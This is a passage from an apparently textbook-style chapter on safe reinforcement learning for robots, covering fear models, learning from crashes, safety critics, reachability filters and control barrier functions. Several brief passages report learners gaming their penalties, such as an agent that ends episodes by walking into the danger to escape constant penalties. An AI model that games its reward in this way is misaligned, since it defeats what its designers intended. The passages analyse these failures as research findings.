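Suppose the buffer holds the latest 100,000 steps. The delivery robot falls down the stairs at step 5,000, learns to keep away, and doesn't fall again. By step 105,000, the fall has dropped out of the buffer. The network continues to change as it learns about corridors and lifts, and because one network produces all the Q-values, those changes also affect its estimates for the landing. The buffer no longer holds anything to correct those estimates, so the network may eventually give the stairs a high value again. A bigger penalty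 doesn't help, because it disappears from the buffer together with the fall. Keeping every experience forever helps little, because a sample from ten million steps will hardly ever include the ten before a fall.

Lipton and colleagues designed a tiny game, *Adventure Seeker*, to demonstrate the problem. A player stands on a hill that rises to the right and moves left or right by about a hundredth of the hill's width each turn. The reward grows with height, but a player who goes too far right falls off. The solution is to climb to a certain point and turn back. The DQN quickly found a good policy, but as training continued, it ended up always going right. They compare this to a robot barber that earns more for a closer shave, where going slightly closer than the best possible shave leads to disaster.

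### A model that remembers danger

Their remedy, intrinsic fear, adds a second neural network, the fear model. It predicts the probability that a catastrophe will follow within a set number of steps, called the fear radius. Someone has to define what counts as a catastrophe, but the learner only needs to recognise one after it has happened.

States are labelled in hindsight. If the fear radius is 5 and an episode ends in a fall after 40 steps, the last 5 states go into a danger buffer and the first 35 into a safe buffer. The fear model trains on equal numbers of examples from both, labelled 1 for danger and 0 for safe, however rare falls become. Because catastrophes are rare, the danger buffer fills slowly and can keep its examples indefinitely, so the model can still train on a fall from step 5,000 at step 5 million.

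This equal mixture makes the output overstate the probability of catastrophe. If a catastrophe really follows only 1% of the states that the learner visits, a fear of 0.5 corresponds to a true probability of about 1%, not an even chance. This overestimate does little harm while the output is used only to set a penalty whose size someone can tune.

The fear model changes behaviour through the number that the Q-network learns to reproduce, known as its target. Leaving out discounting, the target after a step that leads to state s′ is

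target = r + max Q(s′, a′) − λ · F(s′)

Here r is the reward for the step, and max Q(s′, a′) is the Q-value of the best next action a′. F(s′) is the fear model's output for the new state, and λ is the penalty weight. If the step ends in a catastrophe, the target is r − λ. The fear model rates only the state, whereas a safety critic rates an action in a given state.

The choice of λ can reverse a decision. Suppose the delivery robot can take a short route past the stairwell, with a reward of 10 and a fear of 0.3, or a long route with a reward of 8 and a fear of 0.02.

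| Penalty weight λ | Short route | Long route | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 − 3 = 7 | 8 − 0.2 = 7.8 | Long |
| 5 | 10 − 1.5 = 8.5 | 8 − 0.1 = 7.9 | Short |

The two routes are equally good at a weight of about 7.1. The stairwell is the same in both rows, so the robot's caution depends on the weight the designer picked.

The example applies the fear penalty once per route, but the method applies it at every step. If the robot crosses the landing in three steps, with a fear of 0.3 at each step and a weight of 5, the penalty is 4.5 points and the robot chooses the long route after all. If it crosses in two steps, the penalty is only 3 points. The robot can therefore reduce its penalty by hurrying past the stairs, unless the fear model has learned that speed makes the landing more dangerous.

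A designer may worry that all this fear will ruin the robot's performance. Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on the damage. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best policy is in the danger zone with a probability of at most ε, then the policy that is best under the penalties loses at most λε of average reward:

average reward ≥ best possible average reward − λε

The best ordinary policy enters the danger zone so rarely that the penalties lower its score by at most λε. The best policy under the penalties scores at least as high when both are penalized, and removing the penalties can't lower its score. Its ordinary score is therefore within λε of the best possible.

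With λ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the loss is negligible, at most 0.005. In *Adventure Seeker*, however, Lipton and colleagues used λ = 40. If the best policy were in danger 1% of the time, the loss could reach 0.4. At 2.5% or more, the guarantee would be meaningless, because the loss could cover the whole range of rewards. This is a real concern because the game gives the highest rewards near the edge.

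The bound also assumes that the fear model is right. A second theorem shows that the loss caused by the model's errors shrinks as the number of training examples grows, but the guarantee is too loose to be useful without a great many examples. The proof limits the fear model's error rate to 3,200 times a measure of the network's flexibility, divided by the number of examples. If the flexibility is 100, the limit falls below 100% only after 320,000 examples. Neither theorem limits how many catastrophes happen during training.

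### What fear changed in the games

In *Adventure Seeker*, every learner with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs, while the ordinary DQN still fell occasionally. Lipton and colleagues also tried sampling old catastrophes more often without a fear model, but this did not improve on the ordinary DQN.

They then tested Cart-Pole, a standard simulated task in which a cart has to keep a pole upright and stay on the screen. With the short fear radius they used at first, some learners survived for millions of steps, but others failed many times. In the bad runs, the fear model gave a warning for exactly the last 5 moves before a failure, when it was already too late to save the pole. In the better runs, its outputs were often between 0.1 and 0.5, which distinguished slightly risky positions from hopeless ones. With a radius of 20, the fearful learners did far better than the ordinary ones.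 The delivery robot would also need an early warning. If it takes ten steps a second, a radius of 5 covers the last half second, during which it travels 0.5 m at full speed. It needs 0.45 m to stop, so the warning would come almost too late even on a dry floor.

The remaining tests used three Atari games, in which each lost life counted as a catastrophe. In *Asteroids*, the learner with a fear model scored higher and died less often than the ordinary learner. In *Freeway*, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the ordinary learner never scored a point in the time allowed, while the one with the fear model learned to cross. In *Seaquest*, the learner with the fear model scored more but died about as often as the ordinary one. Lipton and colleagues suggest that it may have accepted deaths in exchange for points.

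None of these learners was a robot, and a game restarts after every lost life.

### 11,500 real crashes

In *Learning to Fly by Crashing*, Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta (2017) collected their examples with a physical robot. They put a protective hull around a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, a cheap hobby drone, so that it could withstand the crashes, and flew it into walls, furniture and windows 11,500 times. This took about 40 hours of flight in 20 indoor environments.

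The drone picked a random direction, flew straight until it hit something, returned to where it had started and picked another direction. Its accelerometer registered the moment of impact. As with the fear model, the labels were assigned afterwards. Gandhi and colleagues labelled images from the start of each flight as safe and those from just before the crash as dangerous, and discarded the ones in between. Flying straight made it clear which action had led to the crash, which kept the labels accurate. They also had the partly trained drone fly by itself to gather new crashes in the places where its policy still failed.

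The resulting network predicts whether it is safe to fly straight towards what the camera shows. To steer, the software runs the network separately on the whole image, its left part and its right part. If the way ahead looks safe enough, the drone flies forward and veers towards the safer side. Otherwise it stops and turns towards that side until the way ahead looks clear.

Gandhi and colleagues tested the drone in six places. They compared it with a policy that steers by estimating depth from a single camera image, and with people who flew the drone seeing only its camera image. The table gives the average distance flown over five attempts, each of which ended when the drone hit something or started flying in small circles.

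| Place | Depth estimates | Learned from crashes | Human pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor with glass doors | 3.1 m | 27.9 m | 84.0 m |
| Office floor | 14.0 m | 54.0 m | 99.9 m |
| Entrance with glass walls | 13.4 m | 42.3 m | 119.6 m |
| Hall with right-angled turns | 11.6 m | 22.4 m | 70.6 m |
| Narrow hallway | 24.9 m | 115.2 m | 95.7 m |
| Narrow hallway with chairs | 25.5 m | 86.9 m | 69.3 m |

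The drone trained on crashes flew further than the one using depth estimates in every test location, and further than the human pilots in two hallways. Those hallways were new to it, but two other test locations, the office floor and the entrance, had also been used in training. Its largest advantage over depth estimates was at the glass doors. A depth network tends to estimate the distance to whatever is behind the glass, while the crash data included collisions with glass.

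The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of learning from crashes, since the depth network had learned from different images and for a different purpose. A drone that collides after 22 m, or even 115 m, is also not safe to fly among people. But the experiment shows on real hardware that recorded collisions can teach a robot to avoid later ones, including in places it has never seen. Recordings of good pilots can't easily teach this because they contain few collisions.

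A crash provides more information than a "near" or "far" label. *Collision Replay* (2021) trains a model to estimate how far away a collision is, and compares it with a version of Gandhi and colleagues' near/far classifier. On the classifier's own task, the two scored almost equally for collisions within two steps (0.86 and 0.85 out of 1) and slightly further apart for collisions within eight steps (0.66 and 0.62). Both got worse as the warning time grew, so earlier warnings are less reliable.

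After a crash, a robot still needs to learn which path to take instead. *DevGRU* (2026) used corrected paths to retrain a navigation policy. A person recorded every collision the policy caused, and software calculated a path that would have avoided it. *SEA-Nav* (2026), which trains four-legged robots, lets the robot find the correction itself. After a collision, training often restarts about two seconds before the impact, so the robot can practise the difficult moment without walking the whole route again. This is possible in a simulator, but a real robot may be too damaged to continue.

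### When fear takes over

The drone and the fearful game players had to crash before they could learn. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this by first showing their learner examples of danger. Their results also show what can happen when the fear is set at the wrong level.

Sanchez and colleagues used a simulated world in which an agent has to follow a pavement to a goal. Stepping into the street ends the episode, but the agent gets no penalty for it, so an ordinary learner receives no sign that the street is dangerous. The researchers gave a memory network 38 short sequences of an agent walking towards the danger and 38 of an agent moving in other directions. During training, the network compared the agent's last three views with these examples. If the resemblance to danger exceeded a threshold, the agent lost points.

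Lowering the threshold makes the robot more fearful, as raising the penalty weight does. Suppose the delivery robot's fear network outputs 0.97 at the edge of the stairs, 0.7 on the landing and 0.3 in the corridor that leads there. With a threshold of 0.95, the robot loses points only at the edge. At 0.60, it loses them on the whole landing, and at 0.25 it also loses them in the corridor and every office behind it.

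Sanchez and colleagues tested these three thresholds and an earlier type of fear that compares single images instead of sequences. Episodes lasted at most 150 steps, and the agent rarely reached the goal, so a longer episode usually means the agent stayed out of the street longer.

| Type of fear | Average episode length |
|---|---|
| None | 115 steps |
| Sequences, threshold 0.25 | 129 steps |
| Sequences, threshold 0.60 | 135 steps |
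| Sequences, threshold 0.95 | 108 steps |
| Single images | 61 steps |

With the lowest threshold, the agent avoided anything that looked remotely like danger. In one run it went to a spot where it lost no points. Sanchez and colleagues compare this to generalised anxiety disorder, in which, according to one theory, people store irrelevant features of a threat and so feel constantly at risk. With the highest threshold, the agent explored more and found the goal more often, but its episodes were slightly shorter than those of an agent with no fear.

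Even so, the evidence that the threshold controls caution is weak. The longest episodes came with the middle threshold, not the lowest, and the difference between the two is smaller than the variation in the results. Agents that survived for 135 steps still rarely reached the goal. The average reward for reaching it was 0.001 or less at every threshold, compared with about 0.77 for a method that could use a ready-made optimal policy.

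The single-image version failed in a more alarming way because it penalized the agent almost all the time, wherever the agent was. The agent could stop the penalties only by ending the episode, and the quickest way to do that was to walk into the street, the very danger it was supposed to avoid. A robot under a permanent penalty could likewise learn to trigger its own emergency stop, or do something worse, if that ended the penalty.

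Excessive avoidance is also hard for a robot to correct by itself. If the delivery robot never enters the corridor, it never finds out that the corridor is harmless, or that someone has since put a gate across the stairs. Sanchez and colleagues' memory network doesn't change after its initial training, so their agent's fear can't fade. Lipton and colleagues' danger buffer would still contain the old fall after the gate was in place, and the robot would have to pass the gate safely many times before the safe examples began to balance it. Someone could arrange those visits, for instance by driving the robot slowly past the gate while a person stands by. Until then, someone reading a log with no falls can't tell whether the robot has learned to avoid the stairs or has stopped going near them at all.

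## Learning when to stop and how to recover

A robot that has learned to avoid a stairwell can still fall down it if the warning comes too late. Suppose the delivery robot gets a faster computer, which cuts its response time from 0.2 to 0.1 seconds. It still drives at 1 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s², so it needs 0.25 m to brake and 0.35 m to stop in total. If the warning comes when the robot is 0.30 m from the edge, the robot is still upright, undamaged and touching nothing, but it will fall even if it brakes at once. It rolls 0.10 m before the brakes act, slows over the remaining 0.20 m, and crosses the edge at about 0.45 m/s.

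The point of no return depends on speed and floor surface as well as distance. At half speed the robot needs only 11 cm to stop, so 30 cm is plenty. On the wet floor, where it brakes at 1 m/s², it needs 60 cm. The robot therefore has to learn which combinations of distance, speed and floor still allow it to escape, and which actions will work.

### The risk of an action

A safety critic is a learned estimate of the future risk of taking a given action in a given state. Unlike a fear model, it can therefore give braking and driving on different scores when the robot is in the same place at the same speed. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, train theirs to satisfy

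Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c) · γ · E[Q(s′, a′)]

Here c is 1 if the robot is already violating a limit in state s, for example because it has fallen, and 0 otherwise. The next state is s′, and the robot's action there is a′. E is the average over all possible outcomes. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, gives less weight to violations further ahead.

After each step, the software calculates the right-hand side from what happened and moves the network's output for that state and action slightly towards it. These updates spread information about a fall backwards along the route. If a fall is certain, the value is 1 at the fall, γ one step earlier, γ² two steps earlier, and so on.

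An action counts as too risky when its estimated risk exceeds a threshold. With γ = 0.8 and a threshold of 0.3, the alarm triggers five steps ahead if a fall is certain, because 0.8⁵ is about 0.33 and 0.8⁶ about 0.26. If the delivery robot takes ten steps a second, it covers 0.5 m in five steps at full speed, which is enough. With γ = 0.5 and a threshold of 0.15, the alarm triggers only two steps ahead, or 0.2 m from the edge. Thananjeyan and colleagues used both pairs of settings, in different simulated navigation tasks. A higher γ gives earlier warnings, but if it is too high, the estimated risk spreads over so much of the map that the critic barely distinguishes safe places from dangerous ones.

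### One policy for the task and another for the way out

Most earlier methods trained a single policy to earn rewards and limit risk at the same time. Recovery RL, an early form of the approach this section follows, uses a separate policy for each goal. The task policy learns only to earn rewards. At each step it proposes an action, and the critic estimates its risk. If the risk is below the threshold, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise, the recovery policy, which has learned only to reduce the critic's estimate, chooses the action.

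The critic needs examples of things going wrong before the robot starts to explore. In the navigation tasks, Thananjeyan and colleagues collected these by steering the simulated robot into the nearest obstacle. In a task where a gripper has to lift a red block out of a group without toppling any, they added random errors to its movements near the blocks. This produced 20,000 recorded steps, 363 of them with a toppled block. The robot still performed well when the critic had only 1,000 recorded steps, but performance fell sharply with fewer. If toppled blocks were equally common in the smaller set, 1,000 steps would have contained only about 18 steps with a toppled block.

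Splitting control between a task policy and a recovery policy creates a problem for learning. If the task policy proposes driving towards the stairs and the recovery policy backs the robot away, the software might record "backed away" as the action. The task policy then learns nothing about its proposal and may keep making it. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore record the proposal together with what followed, so the task policy learns that the proposal doesn't advance the task. Without this change, the robot rarely completed the block task.

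They tested the method on six simulated tasks, with ten training runs each, and on a da Vinci surgical robot. The physical arm had to bring its tip within 2 mm of a target, using an overhead camera, without touching plastic obstacles. The measure was

(successes + 1) / (violations + 1)

In simulation, Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times as high as the next best method. On the physical arm it scored about three times as high, based on three runs per method. The score depends on productivity as well as safety, though, so robots with very different safety records can score the same. A robot with 99 successes and 9 collisions scores 10, and so does one with 9 successes and no collisions.

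A more informative figure is the share of violations that happened while the recovery policy was in control. This policy was either a network that picks an action directly or a planner that first simulates several steps in a learned model.

| Task | Recovery by network | Recovery by planner |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 83% | 86% |
| Maze, seen through a camera | 72% | 58% |
| Lifting a block | 95% | 98% |
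| Lifting a block near a moving arm | 55% | 27% |
| Physical arm among obstacles | 0% | not tested |

In the ordinary block task, nearly every violation came after the alarm. Thananjeyan and colleagues count violations that follow a late alarm as failures of recovery, so some of these alarms may have come too late, like the warning at 0.30 m. On the physical arm, however, the critic gave no alarm before any of the collisions.

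Thananjeyan and colleagues find the high percentages encouraging, because a robot that recognises danger but can't escape it could call a human supervisor. This helps only if the robot calls early enough. If it is moving at 1 m/s and gives its warning 0.30 m from the stairs, the supervisor has 0.3 seconds to respond.

### The best outcome still within reach

A safety critic estimates risk on the assumption that the robot will go on behaving as it does now. If the delivery robot has never learned to brake, its critic reports a high risk 0.40 m from the edge, although braking would still save it. Reachability analysis, a branch of control theory, instead asks how well things could turn out if the robot did its best from here on. Its answer is the worst safety margin that the best available actions can still secure:

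V(s) = min { ℓ(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) }

The margin ℓ(s) measures how far the robot is from failure now and is negative once it has failed. The function f(s, a) gives the state that follows action a. The value V is the lower of the present margin and the best value the robot can reach in the next step. A negative V means no available action can prevent failure.

For the stairwell, ℓ can be the distance to the edge. The table shows the robot's motion from the late warning at 0.30 m, as if the floor continued past the edge. A negative distance is how far beyond the edge the robot would stop.

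| Time | Speed | Margin ℓ | Value V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 1.0 m/s | 0.30 m | −0.05 m |
| 0.1 s | 1.0 m/s | 0.20 m | −0.05 m |
| 0.2 s | 0.8 m/s | 0.11 m | −0.05 m |
| 0.3 s | 0.6 m/s | 0.04 m | −0.05 m |
| 0.4 s | 0.4 m/s | −0.01 m | −0.05 m |
| 0.5 s | 0.2 m/s | −0.04 m | −0.05 m |
| 0.6 s | 0 m/s | −0.05 m | −0.05 m |

The recursion works from the bottom row up. At best, the robot stops 5 cm too far, and the minimum carries that result back to the start, where the margin still looks comfortable. From 0.40 m, the same calculation gives +0.05 m.

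Swerving wouldn't help this robot. If its tyres grip as well sideways as they do when braking, its tightest turn at 1 m/s has a radius of v²/a = 0.5 m, twice its braking distance.

A safety filter, which allows actions it judges safe and changes or replaces the rest, can use V directly. Suppose the robot is 0.44 m from the edge and the task policy proposes driving on for another tenth of a second. That would take the robot to 0.34 m, where V is −0.01 m, so the filter orders braking instead and the robot stops with 9 cm to spare. At 0.50 m, the filter would allow the same action. Engineers call this filter "least restrictive" because it intervenes only at the last moment. They usually set the threshold for V slightly above zero to allow for errors and delays.

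Comparing every possible action takes a lot of computation. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, use a simpler test with a single backup policy, such as full braking. A state counts as recoverable if the backup policy avoids failure and brings the robot to a state where it can keep the robot safe indefinitely. The test may reject a state from which a different manoeuvre would have avoided failure.

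With many variables, engineers usually have to learn V by reinforcement learning instead of calculating it exactly. The learning rule includes a discount:

V(s) = (1 − γ) · ℓ(s) + γ · min { ℓ(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) }

The discount helps the learning settle on one answer, but it can also hide a coming failure. With γ = 0.9, the value at 0.30 m is +0.03 m instead of −0.05 m, so a filter with a threshold of zero would classify a robot as safe when it can no longer avoid failure. This is a good reason to end training with γ very close to 1. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, raise γ from 0.85 to 0.9999 during training for their robot arms.

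*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) uses the term "safety critic" for this kind of learned value too, although the value measures a margin rather than a probability.

### Spilled sweets and toppled blocks

There is no simple formula for how close an open bag of sweets is to spilling. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) learn both the margin and the effects of actions from camera images. They first train a world model, which compresses the images into a list of numbers called a latent state and predicts how actions change it. People label recorded images as failures or not, and a classifier trained on these labels supplies ℓ. The software then learns V and the matching recovery policy entirely inside the world model, so this step causes no more real spills.

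In one simulated task, an arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could push and tilt the red blocks as long as neither fell. In one recorded failure, the classifier flagged the failure only at step 28, when the red blocks were lying down. The value V had turned negative at step 14, when they began to tip.

The task policy alone toppled a red block in 36% of 50 runs, even though its training had penalised this. With the filter, the arm toppled a block in 20% of runs and completed the task in all the others. With a safety critic trained in the same world model, it toppled a block in 28% of runs. A stricter threshold for the critic lowered this to 22%, but the arm then failed to finish 70% of its runs. The difference between 20% and 28% is only four runs, so the stronger evidence for the reachability value is that it reduced toppling while still letting the arm finish the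 task.

Nakamura and colleagues ran the hardware test with a Franka arm and an open bag of Skittles. Their data consisted of 1,000 runs with random movements, 150 in which the arm picked up the bag without a spill, and 150 with a spill. They made the task policy reliably bad by training it on demonstrations in which a person lifted the bag by its closed end with the opening secretly sealed.

This policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs (about 73%) without the filter and in four (about 26%) with it. In three of those four runs, it spilled only one Skittle. The filter also didn't disrupt a good policy, which spilled one Skittle in 15 runs both with and without it. When a person controlled the arm, the filter blocked a sharp upward pull but only slowed a sideways movement that could have caused a spill.

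The same filter worked with Skittles bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth. It failed with two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer and whose contents move differently. In one of these tests, the filter intervened before the spill but couldn't prevent it. The new bags looked similar enough to the camera, but the world model had probably never learned how they behave.

Preventing another kind of harm usually requires training another filter. *AnySafe* (2025) tries to avoid this by letting a user supply, while the robot is in use, an image of the outcome to prevent.

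### Failures missing from the data

A world model can predict a spill only if it has learned from something similar. In a simulation by Seo and colleagues, a car drives into a forbidden area that the world model's training data never covered, and the model predicts that the car will jump to a safe place. A filter that relies on this prediction would not intervene.

Their own filter, UNISafe, adds a group of networks that each predict the next latent state. The predictions tend to agree where training data is plentiful and disagree where it is thin. UNISafe treats strong disagreement as a failure in itself. Conformal prediction, described earlier, uses ordinary runs to set the threshold for strong disagreement.

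In another test with the simulated car, Seo and colleagues started with 1,000 expert runs that always avoided danger and added different numbers of random runs. The last two columns show balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe states, so guessing would score 50%.

| Random runs added | States showing a failure | Without uncertainty | UNISafe |
|---|---|---|---|
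| 0 | 0% | 50% | 84% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 79% | 93% |
| 50 | 1.1% | 84% | 93% |
| 100 | 1.9% | 75% | 92% |
| 500 | 6.7% | 97% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 11.3% | 97% | 97% |

Treating unknown situations as dangerous makes up for much of the missing experience, but it brings no benefit once the data contains enough failures. Hundreds of runs with failures in them are practical for a simulated car but rarely for a real robot.

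Seo and colleagues also used a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without the top one falling off. They tried the filters with two task policies, one trained by reinforcement learning and the other by imitating demonstrations.

| Task policy | Filter | Success | Failure | Not finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Reinforcement learning | Without uncertainty | 68% | 30% | 1% |
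| Reinforcement learning | UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| Imitation | None | 52% | 44% | 4% |
| Imitation | Without uncertainty | 42% | 51% | 7% |
| Imitation | UNISafe | 57% | 15% | 28% |

The older kind of filter made the imitation policy less safe. This is likely because a recovery policy chooses the action with the highest estimated value, so it tends to choose unfamiliar actions if the world model overrates them. For example, if ten recovery actions are equally poor but the model rates one of them 5 cm better than it is, the robot will choose that one every time.

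Seo and colleagues tested UNISafe on a physical Franka arm playing Jenga by replaying 50 recorded command sequences that had made the tower collapse. The tower collapsed in 8% of the replays with UNISafe, compared with 82% with the older filter. Because all 50 sequences had ended in failure, the comparison doesn't measure how often UNISafe would interrupt a run that would have succeeded. The blocks also started in the same arrangement every time.

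### Agreement on the wrong answer

Networks trained on the same data can agree and still be wrong. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model on 1,500 runs of a simulated car, then added a slippery zone that made the car move 1.5 times as fast. UNISafe's networks kept agreeing until the car hit an obstacle.

Cao and Bansal's filter instead measures the difference between the predicted latent state and the one computed from the camera image. It then finds the lowest value V among all states within a certain radius of the next predicted state. If the delivery robot's model predicts a value of +5 cm, but the true position could be 7 cm closer to the edge, the lowest value is −2 cm and the robot brakes.

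The radius adapts during operation and has an upper limit. It is a percentile of past errors, and the software moves the percentile up or down after each step:

α_new = α_old + 0.05 · (0.2 − miss)

The percentile is 100 · (1 − α), and "miss" is 1 if the latest error exceeded the radius and 0 if not. A miss lowers α by 0.04, which widens the search, and each step without a miss raises α by 0.01. These changes balance when one step in five is a miss. The method therefore controls the average miss rate over a long run, but does not predict whether the robot's position near the stairs will be among the misses.

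Cao and Bansal ran 480 trials with a physical Franka arm that had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. They tested a new filter and three others, including UNISafe, on 20 successful and 20 failed recordings in each of three conditions, to see whether each filter rescued bad runs and whether it spoiled good ones. Under normal conditions, all four filters rescued many of the failed runs. When the recorded movement suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, only the new filter and UNISafe still rescued many. When the camera images were ten steps old, about two thirds of a second, the new filter rescued twice as many runs as the next best.

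The residual appears only after the model has made a wrong prediction, which may be too late on a wet floor. A robot rolling at a steady 1 m/s moves much the same on wet tiles as on dry ones, so its predictions stay accurate until it brakes. If it starts braking 0.35 m from the edge, it will detect the error too late, because it needs 0.60 m to stop on wet tiles. The simulated car's problem was easier because the slippery zone changed its speed immediately.

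### What a filter has to refuse

Failure detectors set from successful runs can guarantee a limit on false alarms but not on missed failures. A filter set from recorded dangerous actions can guarantee a limit on missed dangers, but not on false alarms. Suppose the filter gives each action a risk score, and a designer has recorded 99 actions that led past the point of no return. If the filter refuses every action that scores at least as high as the fifth-lowest of these, the probability that it will accept a new dangerous action is at most 5%, provided the new action comes from the same conditions.

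A stricter limit requires more recorded dangers, at least 99 for a 1% limit and 999 for 0.1%. The limit applies to each dangerous action separately, so the chance of missing at least one grows with the number of dangerous actions, just as false alarms add up over a run.

The drawback of such a limit is that the robot refuses some safe actions. Suppose the latent state includes the robot's distance from the stairs but not its speed. A robot 0.30 m away can stop easily at 0.5 m/s but not at 1 m/s. Both cases have the same latent state, so a filter has to accept an action in both or refuse it in both.

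Mootz and colleagues measure the overlap between safe and dangerous steps by sorting recorded steps into cells with similar latent states and actions. The overlap is the share of safe steps that lie in a cell with at least one dangerous step. If 90 of 900 safe steps share a cell with a dangerous step, the overlap is 10%. A filter that makes one decision per cell must then refuse at least 10% of the safe steps to refuse every dangerous one. A finer classifier can do better, but no classifier can separate two steps with exactly the same latent state and action.

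Researchers compared three ways of using the safety labels in a visual navigation task. Training a separate image encoder on the labels produced less overlap than adding the labels to the world model's training or placing a classifier on top of that model. At the same permitted miss rate, the robot with the separate encoder also refused the fewest safe actions and reached the most goals.

### When recovery causes trouble

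A least-restrictive filter intervenes only at the last moment, with the strongest correction available. For the delivery robot, that means full braking, which could tip a tall parcel onto the floor. Seo and colleagues saw a similar problem in a harder version of the block task, where the older filter detected the danger late and then commanded abrupt movements that caused the failure.

*Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) describes filters that avoid such hard switches by changing the task policy's action only as much as safety requires. A setting determines how strongly the filters intervene as the robot nears the boundary. Gentler corrections have to start earlier, so the robot loses some freedom of movement.

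The robot can also keep switching between the two policies indefinitely. The recovery policy backs it away from the stairs, the value rises, and the task policy takes over and drives towards them again. In Cao and Bansal's simulations, an arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. UNISafe repeatedly switched to the recovery policy until the arm stalled. This kept failures low when the world model was wrong, but it left many runs unfinished. Cao and Bansal's own filter also left more runs unfinished when the model was wrong, partly because the task policy had never learned to resume after an interruption.

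One remedy is to use two thresholds. The delivery robot could start recovery when V drops below 5 cm and hand back control only once V exceeds 30 cm, much as the robot arm with graded pain must recover fully before it moves to a lower pain class. The robot would then switch less often, but if the task policy still directs it past the stairs, somebody has to provide another route.

The world model may also be unable to predict the effect of a recovery action reliably. In an extension of UNISafe, the robot carries out a recovery action only if the networks predict similar effects. Otherwise, it halts and asks for help. During a Jenga test, the robot continued when the target block had a new colour and halted when the whole scene looked very different.

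Halting suits an arm beside a standing tower. It would help a delivery robot less if the robot were already 0.30 m from the stairs at full speed, because it would no longer have room to brake.

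## Fixed safety limits and learning inside them

The filters in the previous section learned from recorded data how close a robot can come to harm and still escape. Sometimes an engineer can calculate this instead, or change the building so that the robot can't reach the hazard. If the caretaker keeps a gate shut across the stairwell, the delivery robot can't fall down the stairs, however wet the floor is and whatever its policy has learned.

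### Remove, guard, warn

Machine-safety engineers follow an order of preference set by the international standard ISO 12100. They first try to remove a hazard through design. If some danger remains, they add protective measures, such as a fence, a bumper switch or software that limits speed. They use warnings last, and only for any danger that still remains.

The order reflects how much has to go right at the moment of danger. A 40 kg delivery robot carries ½mv² = 20 joules of kinetic energy at 1 m/s and 5 joules at 0.5 m/s. Motors that can't drive it faster than 0.5 m/s therefore cut the energy of a full-speed collision by three quarters, even if the robot never detects the person in its way. A bumper switch helps only if its contact closes and the brakes respond. A warning beep helps only if the person hears it, understands it and has room to step aside.

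Self-regulatory safety can at best count as a protective function, since it depends on sensors, software and brakes all working when the robot needs them. That is a reason to install a stair gate first, even if the robot has learned to avoid stairs. But removing a hazard often makes the robot less useful. At half speed every trip takes twice as long, and a robot inside a fence can't bring parcels to people outside it.

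Sharif (2026), in *Rethinking robotic safety*, argues that fixed cages have become a bottleneck for robots that move around and keep getting new tasks. He proposes a virtual cage that software redraws in real time as the robot and people move. Sharif founded the robot-safety company 3Laws, so he has a stake in this proposal, but he is right that nobody can fence in a delivery robot. Unlike a steel fence, though, a virtual cage can end up in the wrong place when a sensor gives a wrong reading.

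### A speed limit that shrinks with the distance

Suppose the delivery robot must stay at least 0.3 m from every wall. Its margin h is the distance to the wall minus 0.3 m, so h is positive where the robot may be, zero on the boundary and negative in the forbidden zone. This margin can serve as a control barrier function if the robot always has a command available that satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −α · h

The left side is the rate at which the margin changes, and α is a constant that the designer chooses. If the robot drives straight at the wall at speed v, the margin shrinks by v every second, so the condition becomes a speed limit:

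v ≤ α · h

With a margin of 0.5 m and a constant of 2 per second, the speed limit is 1 m/s. The limit falls to 0.5 m/s at a margin of 0.25 m and to zero at the boundary. A robot that always drives at the limit halves its margin about every 0.35 seconds and never reaches the boundary.

*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) sets out the general theorem, in which α · h can be replaced by any increasing function of h that is zero on the boundary. A robot that starts in the safe region and always obeys the condition stays there. The mathematician Nagumo had shown in the 1940s that a robot stays safe if the margin doesn't shrink on the boundary itself, but that doesn't tell a controller how to behave on the way there. Some later methods required the margin never to shrink anywhere, which would stop the delivery robot from moving closer to a wall. The modern condition lets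 the robot approach the wall, provided it slows down.

To use the condition as a safety filter, the software looks for the permitted command u that is closest to the policy's proposal k:

minimise ‖u − k‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α · h

Suppose the policy of a robot that can move in any direction proposes 0.8 m/s towards the wall and 0.6 m/s along it. If the margin is 0.2 m, the robot may approach the wall at 0.4 m/s at most, so the filter lowers the speed towards the wall to 0.4 m/s and leaves the speed along it unchanged. The filter works regardless of how the policy produced its proposal, so engineers can put it behind a neural network. The condition also handles small disturbances. If somebody nudges the robot 0.1 m into the forbidden zone, h is −0.1 m and the filter makes the robot back out at 0.2 m/s or more.

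The right constant depends on how hard the robot can brake. To follow the limit, the robot has to slow down at a rate of α · v, which at 1 m/s is 2 m/s², exactly what the delivery robot can manage on a dry floor. On the mopped landing it can brake at only 1 m/s², so it exceeds the limit as soon as it has to slow down. It would need the whole 0.5 m to stop, and the 0.2 m it travels before the brakes respond would take it past the boundary. With a constant of 1 per second, the robot can brake hard enough to follow the limit on the wet floor, but it has to start slowing down 1 m before the boundary, even on dry days.

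### A sensor that reads 20 cm too far

In the next example, the distance sensor reads 0.2 m too far. The table shows the dry-floor robot from the moment its measured margin is 0.5 m. The robot drives at the limit and, to keep the arithmetic simple, responds without delay.

| Time | Speed | Measured margin | True margin |
|---|---|---|---|
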